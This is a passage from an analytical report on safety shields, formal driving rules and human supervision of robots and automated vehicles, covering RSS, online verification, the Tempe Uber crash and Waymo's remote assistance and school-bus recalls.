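If the share of steps roughly equals the share of time, the operator steered the robot for about 38 minutes per task with the earlier method and about 20 minutes with PACT. The second study, *UniIntervene* (2026), gives part of the operator's job to an AI agent. Compared with HIL-SERL, it raised average success by 8.6% and cut human interventions by 57%. The agent resembles a learned blocker and can make mistakes. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), keeps a human override as an extra layer of safety.

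These intervention rates understate the human labour because they count only the steps during which the person controlled the robot. An operator who must be ready to take over has to watch the rest of the training as well. A falling rate normally means that the policy is improving, but the rate would also fall if the operator became less attentive. The success rates are fairly imprecise too. *UniIntervene++* measures success in 60 trials per task, so a measured rate of 80% could reflect a true rate of about 70% to 90%.

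Robot hands with many joints make corrections more valuable and harder to give. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning can train a robot with a simple gripper to a high standard within hours, but a hand with 16 independently moving joints takes far more effort. Every exploratory mistake uses up robot time and requires someone to reset the scene and look after the hardware. A person who takes over before a failure prevents this damage, but the learner then never experiences the failure. The moment of the takeover still indicates that the person expected the robot's current course to end badly, and the paper proposes using this information in a world model, a learned model of what the robot's actions lead to.

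Some human corrections are not worth copying. *ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, notes that people find these complex robots difficult to steer, so the quality of their corrections varies. It also cites evidence that if the operator's hand position doesn't match the robot's at takeover, the robot's hand can jump abruptly, and its policy may perform worse after the person hands back control. ROVE therefore treats human corrections as data of mixed quality.

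## Formal safety rules in automated driving

On a busy motorway, a car can have other vehicles in front, behind and on both sides. If their drivers all steered towards it, it could not avoid a crash. A shield that treated those drivers as opponents, as the tank's shield treats the water, would find no winning region there, and the car could comply only by staying parked. Formal driving rules therefore assume that other road users behave reasonably, and the numbers used to define "reasonably" matter a great deal.

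### Never causing a crash

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set out the best-known rules of this kind, which they call Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They wrote it at Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology. Their aim is a car that never causes a crash, since no car can promise never to be in one. It should also be cautious enough to make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. They started from the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others, and turned it into five rules:

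- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on right of way if others fail to give it.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a proof because, as with aircraft, testing alone cannot establish that a car is safe enough. Human drivers in the United States have a fatal accident about once in a million hours of driving. A system with the same rate would have a 37% chance of completing a million test hours without one. The researchers think society will expect automated cars to be a thousand times safer than human drivers. Testing for that level of safety would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software. A simulator could supply the miles, but a new driving policy might confuse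 human drivers in ways that the simulator doesn't reproduce.

### The safe following distance

To make the first rule precise, RSS considers the worst case that a following car should expect. The car in front brakes hard. The car behind takes a moment to respond, and may even be accelerating during that time, before it brakes too. The distance it needs is

d = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B),

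or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's highest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b or more, and it assumes that the front car brakes at no more than B. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last is the front car's.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), one behind the other. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² during that time, while the front car may brake at up to 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 10.4 metres before it responds and speeds up to 21.5 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the safe distance is 43.2 metres. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, the safe distance is 23.9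 metres.

When the gap becomes too short, the rear car must make what RSS calls a proper response. It may accelerate at up to *a* for the response time, and must then brake at *b* or more until the gap is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions uses induction, like the proof for the tank's shield. Every dangerous stretch begins at a safe distance, and the proper response is always enough to stop in time from there. If all drivers followed the full set of RSS rules and the rules' assumptions held, there would be no crashes.

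A car can apply the rule to each nearby vehicle separately and then obey the strictest limit on its acceleration. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions to make this possible. If they had also required a car to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, it might have had to accelerate and brake at the same time.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that RSS is safe and optimal for motion along the lane. The same project translated the verified model into Python so that the safety proof carries over to the code. Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that RSS breaks safety down into conditions that engineers can check, whatever method the car uses to choose its actions.

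### Who chooses the numbers

Small changes to the assumptions have large effects on the distance. All the figures below are for two cars at 20 m/s.

| Rear car's braking | Front car's braking | Response time | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 0.5 s | 24 m |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 0.5 s | 43 m |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 0.5 s | 48 m |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 1 s | 63 m |
| 4 m/s² | stops instantly | 0.5 s | 68 m |

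Longer safe distances between cars reduce how much traffic a road can carry. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the safe distance, a lane carries about 2,500 cars an hour when that distance is 24 metres and about 1,500 when it is 43 metres.

Shorter distances are dangerous if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Suppose a car keeps a gap of 24 metres because it is expected to brake at 6 m/s², but its worn brakes slow it at only 4 m/s². If the car in front makes an emergency stop at 8 m/s², the rear car hits it at about 12 m/s. A gap of 43 metres would have prevented this collision, but if the front car braked at 10 m/s², the rear car would still hit it at about 6 m/s, even though it had followed the rule exactly.

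Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. Treating every car ahead as if it could stop instantly would be safest, but would prevent normal traffic flow. They argue that regulators should set the values, which could differ between human and automated drivers and between dry and icy roads. Setting them is a political decision as well as a technical one, because it determines how much risk and delay everyone on the road must accept.

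According to *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, from the engineering association IEEE, IEEE standard 2846-2022 defines a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users. IEEE later set out to add scenarios and types of road user, and approved an amendment in 2025.

Developers still have to choose values for these assumptions. A companion document, recommended practice 3321 (IEEE, 2024), describes ways to choose values for a given situation, update them as the situation changes and validate the choice. Following it does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. The standards make developers' assumptions easier to compare, but two companies could apparently follow them and still keep different distances.

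### Checking each plan before driving it

Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, criticise RSS for assuming that other people follow common-sense rules, which they may not do in reality. Their alternative, online verification, checks every planned movement against everything that other road users could lawfully do. It works in four steps:

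1. A planner, which may be a learned policy, proposes a movement based on what the others will most likely do.
2. The verifier computes each road user's reachable set, counting only lawful movements.
3. It finds the last moment in the plan at which the car could still escape by braking or swerving.
4. From that moment, it computes a fallback manoeuvre that avoids all the reachable sets and ends where the car can stay safe, such as at a standstill.

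The car may follow the plan only up to that last moment, and only if the verifier has found a fallback. The process then repeats with a new plan. If that plan fails the check, the car continues with the previous one and carries out its fallback if necessary. Since the car starts at a standstill, it always has a verified manoeuvre available. This is a Simplex filter that computes new fallbacks as the traffic changes.

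The filter can intervene later if it considers swerving as well as braking. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 50 km/h. With Pek and Althoff's limits of 4 m/s² for braking and 8 m/s² sideways, and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, it has to start braking 28 metres away but can wait until 17 metres to swerve into a free lane.

Pek and Althoff tested the method in 127 drives with a BMW 7 Series, all without a collision. In one test, they replaced the normal planner with a deliberately bad one that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. When this planner accelerated towards a foam car, the verifier's fallback stopped the BMW directly in front of it. In other tests, the BMW swerved to avoid a simulated car that cut in and braked, and a foam pedestrian with software-simulated movements. These were simple, staged situations, so they show that a real car can carry out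 the fallbacks, but not how often the method would fail in ordinary traffic.

To measure how often the verifier would intervene in dense traffic, Pek and Althoff recorded four trips by a human driver along a 17-kilometre route near Munich. They then ran the verifier on the recordings, treating the driver's choices as the plan. On the trip with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64%) would have triggered a fallback, which amounts to roughly 23 seconds of a 23-minute drive.

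| Reason for the fallback | Checks | Pek and Althoff's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | justified |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the road | 3 | justified |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the model | 33 | unjustified |
| Software failed to find an existing fallback | 14 | unjustified |
| Vehicle drove off the edge of the map | 7 | unjustified |

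More than half of the interventions were therefore unnecessary, mostly because the model lacked right-of-way rules and predicted that oncoming cars would turn across the BMW's path. Pek and Althoff think passengers would hardly have noticed these interventions. The longest unjustified fallback would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. But a driver behind might have noticed. The verifier never controlled the car on these trips, so the recordings cannot show how other traffic would have reacted.

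The method covers lawful behaviour, but people often break the law. *SinD 2.0* (2026), a collection of drone recordings from junctions with traffic lights, reports red-light running rates for motor vehicles of 18% at one site in Chongqing and 14% at another. Pek and Althoff's prediction software can widen a road user's reachable set after that person misbehaves, but this may be too late if a driver runs a red light at speed. They say that if a crash happens, the verifier can prove that someone else broke the law. This would help settle who was responsible, but it would not protect the people in the car. Their objection to RSS therefore applies partly to their own method, although their method does at least account for every lawful move.

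Other planners use the same idea. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), each component that proposes a manoeuvre must also supply a fail-safe version, and a verifier checks that it would avoid collisions with all other road users even under worst-case assumptions.

### Traffic law in temporal logic

To predict lawful behaviour or make a car obey the law, engineers need traffic rules that a computer can check. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues translated rules for German motorways into metric temporal logic, which adds time windows to the usual operators of temporal logic. They worked from the German traffic code, an international treaty, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They wrote each rule first in exact ordinary language, so that lawyers could check it, and then as a formula.

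Their rule on following distance is, slightly simplified,

G((same lane and vehicle ahead and not O[0,3](vehicle starts to cut in)) → safe distance).

The car must always keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in its lane, except that it has three seconds to restore the gap after someone cuts in. Without this exception, any driver could make the car break the rule by pulling in front of it. The formal rule expresses the exception with the operator O[0,3], which means "at least once in the past three seconds".

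Legal language is often vague, so Maierhofer and colleagues had to choose numerical thresholds. A driver may pass slow traffic on the right only at a "slightly higher" speed, which they defined as less than 20 km/h faster. A vehicle is in congestion if at least three vehicles ahead in its lane are moving at 10 km/h or less. Braking without a vehicle ahead counts as "abrupt" once deceleration reaches 2 m/s². Unlike a court, which can consider the circumstances, a monitor applies the same thresholds every time.

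Maierhofer and colleagues used the formulas to check recordings, each several seconds long, of more than 2,500 vehicles. A vehicle failed a rule if it broke that rule at any moment.

| Rule | Vehicles that kept it |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.9% |
| Keep to the speed limit | 77.9% |
| Do not brake unnecessarily | 94.9% |
| Do not pass illegally on the right | 99.2% |
| Do not impede traffic | 99.8% |
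| All rules tested | 36.6% |

Every vehicle also kept the rules on stopping, reversing and forming an emergency lane, but the relevant situations did not occur in the recordings. The violations were spread across many drivers, with 63% of vehicles breaking at least one rule. The failure rates for the separate rules add up to 65%, so hardly any vehicle can have broken more than one.

The following-distance result is striking because the test was so lenient. It assumed that drivers react in 0.3 seconds and can brake almost as hard as the vehicle ahead. Under these assumptions, two cars at 20 m/s need a gap of only 7 metres, compared with 24 or 43 metres in the RSS examples. A more realistic reaction time of 1 second would increase the required gap to 21 metres, and more drivers would have failed.

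Given these results, a driving policy that imitates recorded drivers may learn to follow too closely and drive too fast, so a formal rule would often have to correct it. Maierhofer and colleagues argue that strict compliance need not disrupt traffic, since automated cars react faster than people and can safely follow at shorter distances.

A car sometimes cannot sensibly obey every rule, such as when it has to cross a solid line to get around a broken-down lorry. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, describes planners that rank the rules and relax the less important ones when necessary. It also notes that robustness scores can measure how far a car complies with a rule. Someone has to decide the ranking. Ranking the rules makes planning more flexible but weakens the guarantee, because the car may break any rule that ranks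 below another.

### Shields around learned driving policies

Learned driving policies can break even simple rules. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) tested four research systems in simulation. LMDrive ran the most red lights, at 2.89 per kilometre on its worst set of routes. Transfuser never ran more than 0.21 per kilometre, but it ignored up to 1.54 stop signs per kilometre, on routes where LMDrive ignored none. A policy's good record on one rule is therefore weak evidence that it will follow another. Most of the red-light violations happened after the light had been red for some time, so a shield with a basic traffic-light rule could have prevented many of them if it detected the light correctly.

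Driving shields also have to allow for delays in perception. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes shields that prevent collisions with another car when information about that car arrives late. The researchers set up a safety game in which the other driver may brake or accelerate in any way the model allows, and the shield must respond based on an outdated observation. In a driving simulator, they increased the delay in half-second steps. With longer delays, the shield intervened earlier and for longer, and sometimes switched on and off repeatedly during a single run.

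Under the RSS formula, if half a second of delay has the same effect as half a second of extra response time, the 43-metre gap grows to 63 metres. The simulator results cover when and for how long the shield intervened. A shield could prevent every collision by keeping the car parked, so engineers would also need to know how much it slows the journey to judge whether it is practical.

A common measure of interference is the intervention rate, the share of visited states in which the shield rejects the policy's proposed action. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) treats a high rate as a sign that the shield and the policy are badly matched. The rate alone can't show which of them is at fault. In Pek and Althoff's recordings, the human driver caused some interventions, and gaps in the verifier's model caused others.

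The same paper, which uses a simple vehicle model, also requires the shield and the real system to have the same vehicle mass and the same available braking and accelerating forces. This matters for cars because their load changes from trip to trip. If a load makes a car 20% heavier and the braking force stays the same, its deceleration falls from 6 to 5 m/s², and the safe distance in the RSS example rises from 24 to 32 metres.

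### What manufacturers have published

The mathematical guarantee in Mobileye's published RSS proofs covers only planning and assumes that the car correctly detects the vehicles around it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose handling detection errors with at least two independent sensing systems. If the systems fail independently and each makes a dangerous mistake about once in 32,000 hours, both will do so in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Engineers could then test each system on a manageable amount of recorded driving, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate at about 100,000 hours. However, heavy rain or an unusual object could mislead both systems at once, so their failures may not be independent. The RSS proofs are also not evidence about how any particular Mobileye product performs on the road.

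Nvidia supplies computers and software for automated cars. Its *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes Halos, a safety system that pairs the company's learned driving model, Alpamayo, with independent safety checks. The website Self Driving Cars 360 describes these checks as deterministic, rule-based functions designed to behave within defined bounds. They include automatic emergency braking and lane-departure warnings.

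This resembles a Simplex filter, but it is a design description, not a published guarantee. An outsider can't use it to work out how often the checks override the driving model, how many dangerous actions they miss or how often they brake unnecessarily. Pek and Althoff's study is much smaller than a commercial deployment, but it includes an outline of the proof and a count of unnecessary interventions.

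According to daily.dev's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Software Debuts in All-New Mercedes-Benz CLA*, a summary of a company post, Nvidia's combination of learned driving and rule-based checks is also used in a consumer car, the Mercedes-Benz CLA, with a US launch planned by the end of 2026. The car has level 2 driver assistance, so it can steer, accelerate and brake, but a human driver has to supervise it at all times.

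## Safety drivers and remote operators

The driver who supervises that Mercedes is one of three kinds of human check on automated vehicles on public roads. This driver sits at the wheel, watches the road and can take over at any moment. A monitor rides in the car and has no steering wheel or pedals to use, but can order it to stop. A remote assistant works in an office and responds to requests for help from many cars. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the remote job at Aurora, a driverless truck company, to that of a dispatcher who advises a human driver.

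| | Driver at the wheel | Monitor in the car | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | The road, all the time | The road, from the passenger seat | Camera and sensor views, usually after the car requests help |
| What they can command | Steering, brakes and accelerator | A stop | An answer, an approval or a suggested path; at some companies, very slow movement |
| What they can do in time | Brake or swerve, if they notice the danger early enough | Stop the car, but not steer around anything | Help a car that has stopped or slowed down |
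| What happens if they do nothing | The car drives on | The car drives on | The car waits, pulls over or decides for itself |

A car moving at 20 m/s travels 40 metres during a two-second reaction, before it begins to slow. Braking at 6 m/s² takes another 33 metres, so a safety driver or remote operator has to start reacting at least 73 metres from an obstacle to stop before hitting it.

### How long a takeover takes

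Many drivers need more than two seconds to take over control. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues found a mean takeover time of 2.7 seconds, during which a car moving at 20 m/s travels 54 metres. The averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 to 19.8 seconds, or 14 to 396 metres of travel at that speed. People responded faster in urgent situations and after some practice, and more slowly when holding a device such as a phone.

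Takeover times also vary widely between individuals. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a motorway simulator to take back control when there was no emergency, and the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Drivers can need more time to regain full control after their hands are on the wheel. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers' steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle after a takeover.

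Professional safety drivers seem to be much faster. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016) calculated an average reaction time of 0.83 seconds from the takeovers that companies testing cars in California had reported to the state. But these are the companies' own figures, and they cover only takeovers, so they leave out any danger that the driver never noticed.

Most of the experiments also gave people an alert. A safety driver often gets none, because the software that would issue it has failed to detect the danger.

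### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 s | The operator looked down |
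| 5.6 s | The radar detected Herzberg about 110 metres ahead, with the car travelling at 44 mph (20 m/s) |
| 5.6 to 1.2 s | The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object |
| 1.2 s | The software recognised that a collision was imminent but held back braking for one second |
| About 1 s | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 s | An alarm sounded and the car began to slow gently |
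| 0.02 s | The operator took hold of the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked less than a second later.

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and its developers had not designed it to handle people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it predicted her path without using her earlier positions, so it failed to detect that she was moving into the car's lane.

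Uber had built in the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard. If a crash was unavoidable after that second, the software only sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but the alarm sounded when the car was about 4 metres from impact.

The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with these functions on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. These are the manufacturer's own simulations, but they suggest that this simple, independent safeguard would probably have saved her life.

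The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber could have checked recordings of its operators but rarely did, and some months before the crash it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The other factors the board listed were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

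The NTSB said an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The distances support this, since a driver who took 2.7 seconds to react and then braked at 6 m/s² would have needed about 87 metres to stop, and the radar had detected Herzberg at 110 metres.

The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator alone therefore bore criminal responsibility, although the NTSB had found that Uber's decisions contributed to the crash.

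### Tesla's monitors

When Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, it put an employee in the front passenger seat of each car. techyes (2026) reported that most of the cars still had one. An employee in the passenger seat has a clearer view than a remote assistant and no transmission delay, but cannot steer around a pedestrian, and stopping in a traffic lane is itself dangerous. Tesla moved the employee to the driver's seat for trips that included motorways.

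US companies have to report crashes involving automated driving to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). By early 2026, Tesla had reported 14 from its Austin service. It had the crash descriptions withheld as confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the monitor pressed stop, pressed it too late or had no reason to press it. Waymo and Zoox, two other robotaxi companies, told Congress that they do not request confidentiality for these descriptions.

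The number of crashes also does not measure how many crashes the monitors prevented. Estimating that would require Tesla to publish how often monitors stopped the car and what would probably have happened otherwise.

### What remote assistants do

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff worked. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), says that all seven refused to disclose how often these workers intervene. There is therefore no public figure for requests per mile.

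Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published the most about staffing. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time. They supported 3,000 vehicles, which drove more than four million miles a week. That is one assistant for about every 43 vehicles, and about 340 miles driven for each hour an assistant was on duty. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) adds that about half of the assistants work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan.

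These figures are weak evidence of how often cars need help. The fleet would be sending a request about every 6 miles if each assistant handled 60 an hour, but only every 340 miles if each handled one an hour. Waymo told Markey in its letter that requests per mile are falling and that cars resolve most of their questions before anyone replies.

Motional, another robotaxi developer, also published a trend in its remote interactions but not how often they occur. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of these interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. This suggests that its cars got better at driving around obstacles, but it doesn't show whether the total number of requests fell.

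Remote assistants respond too slowly to prevent an imminent collision. Waymo puts the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds", and a car travelling at 20 m/s would cover 60 metres in three seconds. The company leaves all collision avoidance to the car, which keeps driving or waits while the assistant considers the question.

Transmission accounts for only a small part of that time. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. A report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office lists typical delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds for the other companies, with a worst case of 500 at May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but notes that nobody has established a limit for remote advice.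 When the car is stationary, getting the right answer from the operator matters far more than a delay of a tenth of a second.

The companies' letters describe different limits on what remote staff may do:

- Aurora's staff can only advise. If nobody answers, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway.
- May Mobility's staff can suggest or approve choices that take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour.
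- Motional's staff can approve the car's plan or propose another path.
- Waymo's staff answer questions and suggest paths. A specially trained US team can also move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never done so outside training.
- Tesla's staff can take direct control as a last resort once the car has slowed to 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph.

May Mobility's staff most closely resemble the human approvers in this report, since the car needs their permission for certain actions. Tesla limits its remote drivers to 10 mph. At that speed, a car travels 9 metres during a two-second reaction, compared with 40 metres at about 45 mph. The low limit makes remote driving more manageable but restricts it to recovering stranded cars.

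All seven companies also say that their vehicles will reject dangerous advice, so the human and the software check each other. A vehicle that requests help because its software is uncertain must then assess whether the advice is safe.

Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and get a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Answering separate requests may be less tiring than watching continuously for rare dangers. Waymo checks its assistants' answers for correctness and suspends those who make mistakes until they have retrained, but its letter doesn't include an error rate.

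### The school-bus violations

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In October 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an investigation after a Waymo car with no safety driver failed to remain stopped for one in Atlanta.

Waymo traced its cars' failure to stay stopped for school buses to a feature meant to keep them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release in August changed how the cars predicted the behavior of other road users. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then drove on because the software classified them as obstructing it. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November and declared a recall in December. The recall report does not mention remote assistance.

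Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Austin's school district had counted five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

A remote assistant did play a part in at least one later case. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

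The car was correct to stop, but the human's answer led it to break the law. In the recall, by contrast, the software itself decided to move. The promise that cars reject unsafe advice offers limited protection in a case like this. A car can check whether a suggested path is clear of people, but it is poorly placed to correct an answer it requested because its software's own assessment was uncertain.

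In his report, Markey asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection played a part. The assistant was in Michigan, so the case is not evidence against Waymo's overseas staff. A slow connection is an unlikely explanation, because the car had been stationary and the stop arms were still out when it moved off. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published these preliminary findings in March.

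Five human drivers also passed the bus at that stop, four of them before the Waymo car did. An assistant who saw the traffic moving might have assumed that the bus was not loading, though the NTSB has not suggested this.

Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reported that the NTSB was also investigating a violation on 25 March. On 9 November, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reported that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since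 March.

Investigators have not said publicly how many of the other violations followed a remote operator's answer. If several did, Waymo might have to change the questions, the training or what a car does after a "No", as well as updating the software again.

### Crash rates with nobody at the wheel

Waymo's cars have far fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in every major comparison so far. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two studies by Kusano and colleagues, covering 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction in the second study was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison based on insurance claims.

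The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published an independent study in July 2026. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's own figures from September cover the most driving, at 271 million miles (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). Waymo estimates that there were 841 fewer injury crashes, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026).

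| Comparison | Driverless miles | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | 80% for crashes with a reported injury, 55% for police-reported crashes |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 92% for injury claims, 88% for property damage |
| IIHS, 2026 | about 50 million | 68% for crashes |
| Waymo, September 2026 | 271 million | 82% for injury crashes |

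The percentages differ partly because the studies count different events. The overall reduction in crashes is too large for chance to explain. The IIHS rate implies about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 200, and Waymo's figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had roughly 1,030.

The choice of human benchmark is more open to dispute. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, objects that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. The result also varied by city, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception. But the insurance study found almost the same reductions when it compared Waymo only with recent cars with modern driver assistance, so newer vehicles alone do not explain the gap.

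Cars with a low crash rate can also break traffic rules. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice on the same day, once because cars had entered closed motorway lanes and once because they had not stayed stopped for police hand signals. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. None involved a collision, so, like the school-bus violations, they don't count towards the crash rate. California considered entering construction zones an imminent hazard and banned Waymo's driverless cars from its motorways. Waymo then stopped using motorways nationwide. It did not yet have a remedy for the hand-signal failures.

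### Why these figures don't isolate supervision

These crash rates come from cars that have nobody at the wheel but do have remote assistants. The rates describe the car and the assistant together and can't be used to separate their effects, so they don't show that cars are safer without human supervision. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated cars, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that what matters is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together.

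Comparing driverless cars with cars that have safety drivers doesn't show how many crashes the drivers prevent. Companies remove the driver when they think the software is ready, and keep one for new software, new cities and difficult roads. A supervised fleet could therefore crash more often even if its drivers prevented many accidents. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* describes a study by Chen and Shladover (2024) that compared supervised test cars, driverless cars from Waymo and Cruise, and human Uber drivers, all in San Francisco. The groups still differed in their software and in when and where they drove.

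Disengagement counts have similar problems. A disengagement occurs when a test driver takes over or the system hands back control, and California has required companies to report them each year. Waymo reported 21 in about 629,000 miles in 2020 and 292 in 2.3 million miles in 2021. The rate rose from one per 30,000 miles to one per 8,000, but Waymo was expanding its tests on the crowded streets of San Francisco at the time, so the increase does not show that its software got worse.

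As with human corrections in robot training, the count also falls when operators pay less attention, and the companies decide which takeovers to include.

The most direct evidence about safety drivers comes from simulating what would have happened without them. In 2020, Schwall and colleagues at Waymo did this for 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, nearly all of it with a trained operator in the car. They counted 18 actual collisions and minor contacts, and in their simulations another 29 would have happened if the operator had not taken over. These figures suggest that operators prevented about 60% of the contacts. The estimate depends on Waymo's assumptions about how the car and other road users would have behaved, and it applies to 2020 software.

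A similar estimate for remote assistance would require a record of each question, the answer, the delay and what the car would have done without help. NHTSA has asked Waymo for part of this record in its investigation of a January 2026 crash in Santa Monica, California, in which a car hit a child near a school and caused minor injuries. NHTSA's questions, as reproduced in Waymo's reply, include whether a person was supervising from inside the car, when the car requested remote help and how long the connection delayed that help. The NTSB describes remote actions only after the impact, when an assistant called the emergency services and directed the car to the kerb.

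## Gaps in specifications and in the models behind them

A proof covers only a specification and a model, and a real harm can fall outside both. Before the crash in Tempe, Uber's software never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian. A shield that enforced the rule "never hit a pedestrian" using that software's output would have let the car drive on, and its proof would still have been correct.

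### How a proved shield can still permit harm

Herzberg's case is a failure of grounding, the step that connects a symbol such as "pedestrian" to what the sensors measure. *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this step explicit by giving the labels in each state a certainty between 0 and 1. Allowing for uncertainty helps with random errors. If a detector misses a person in 10% of frames at random, it will miss them in five consecutive frames only once in 100,000 times. Allowing for uncertainty helps much less if the developers never planned for people who cross outside a crosswalk, because the software may then be wrong in every frame.

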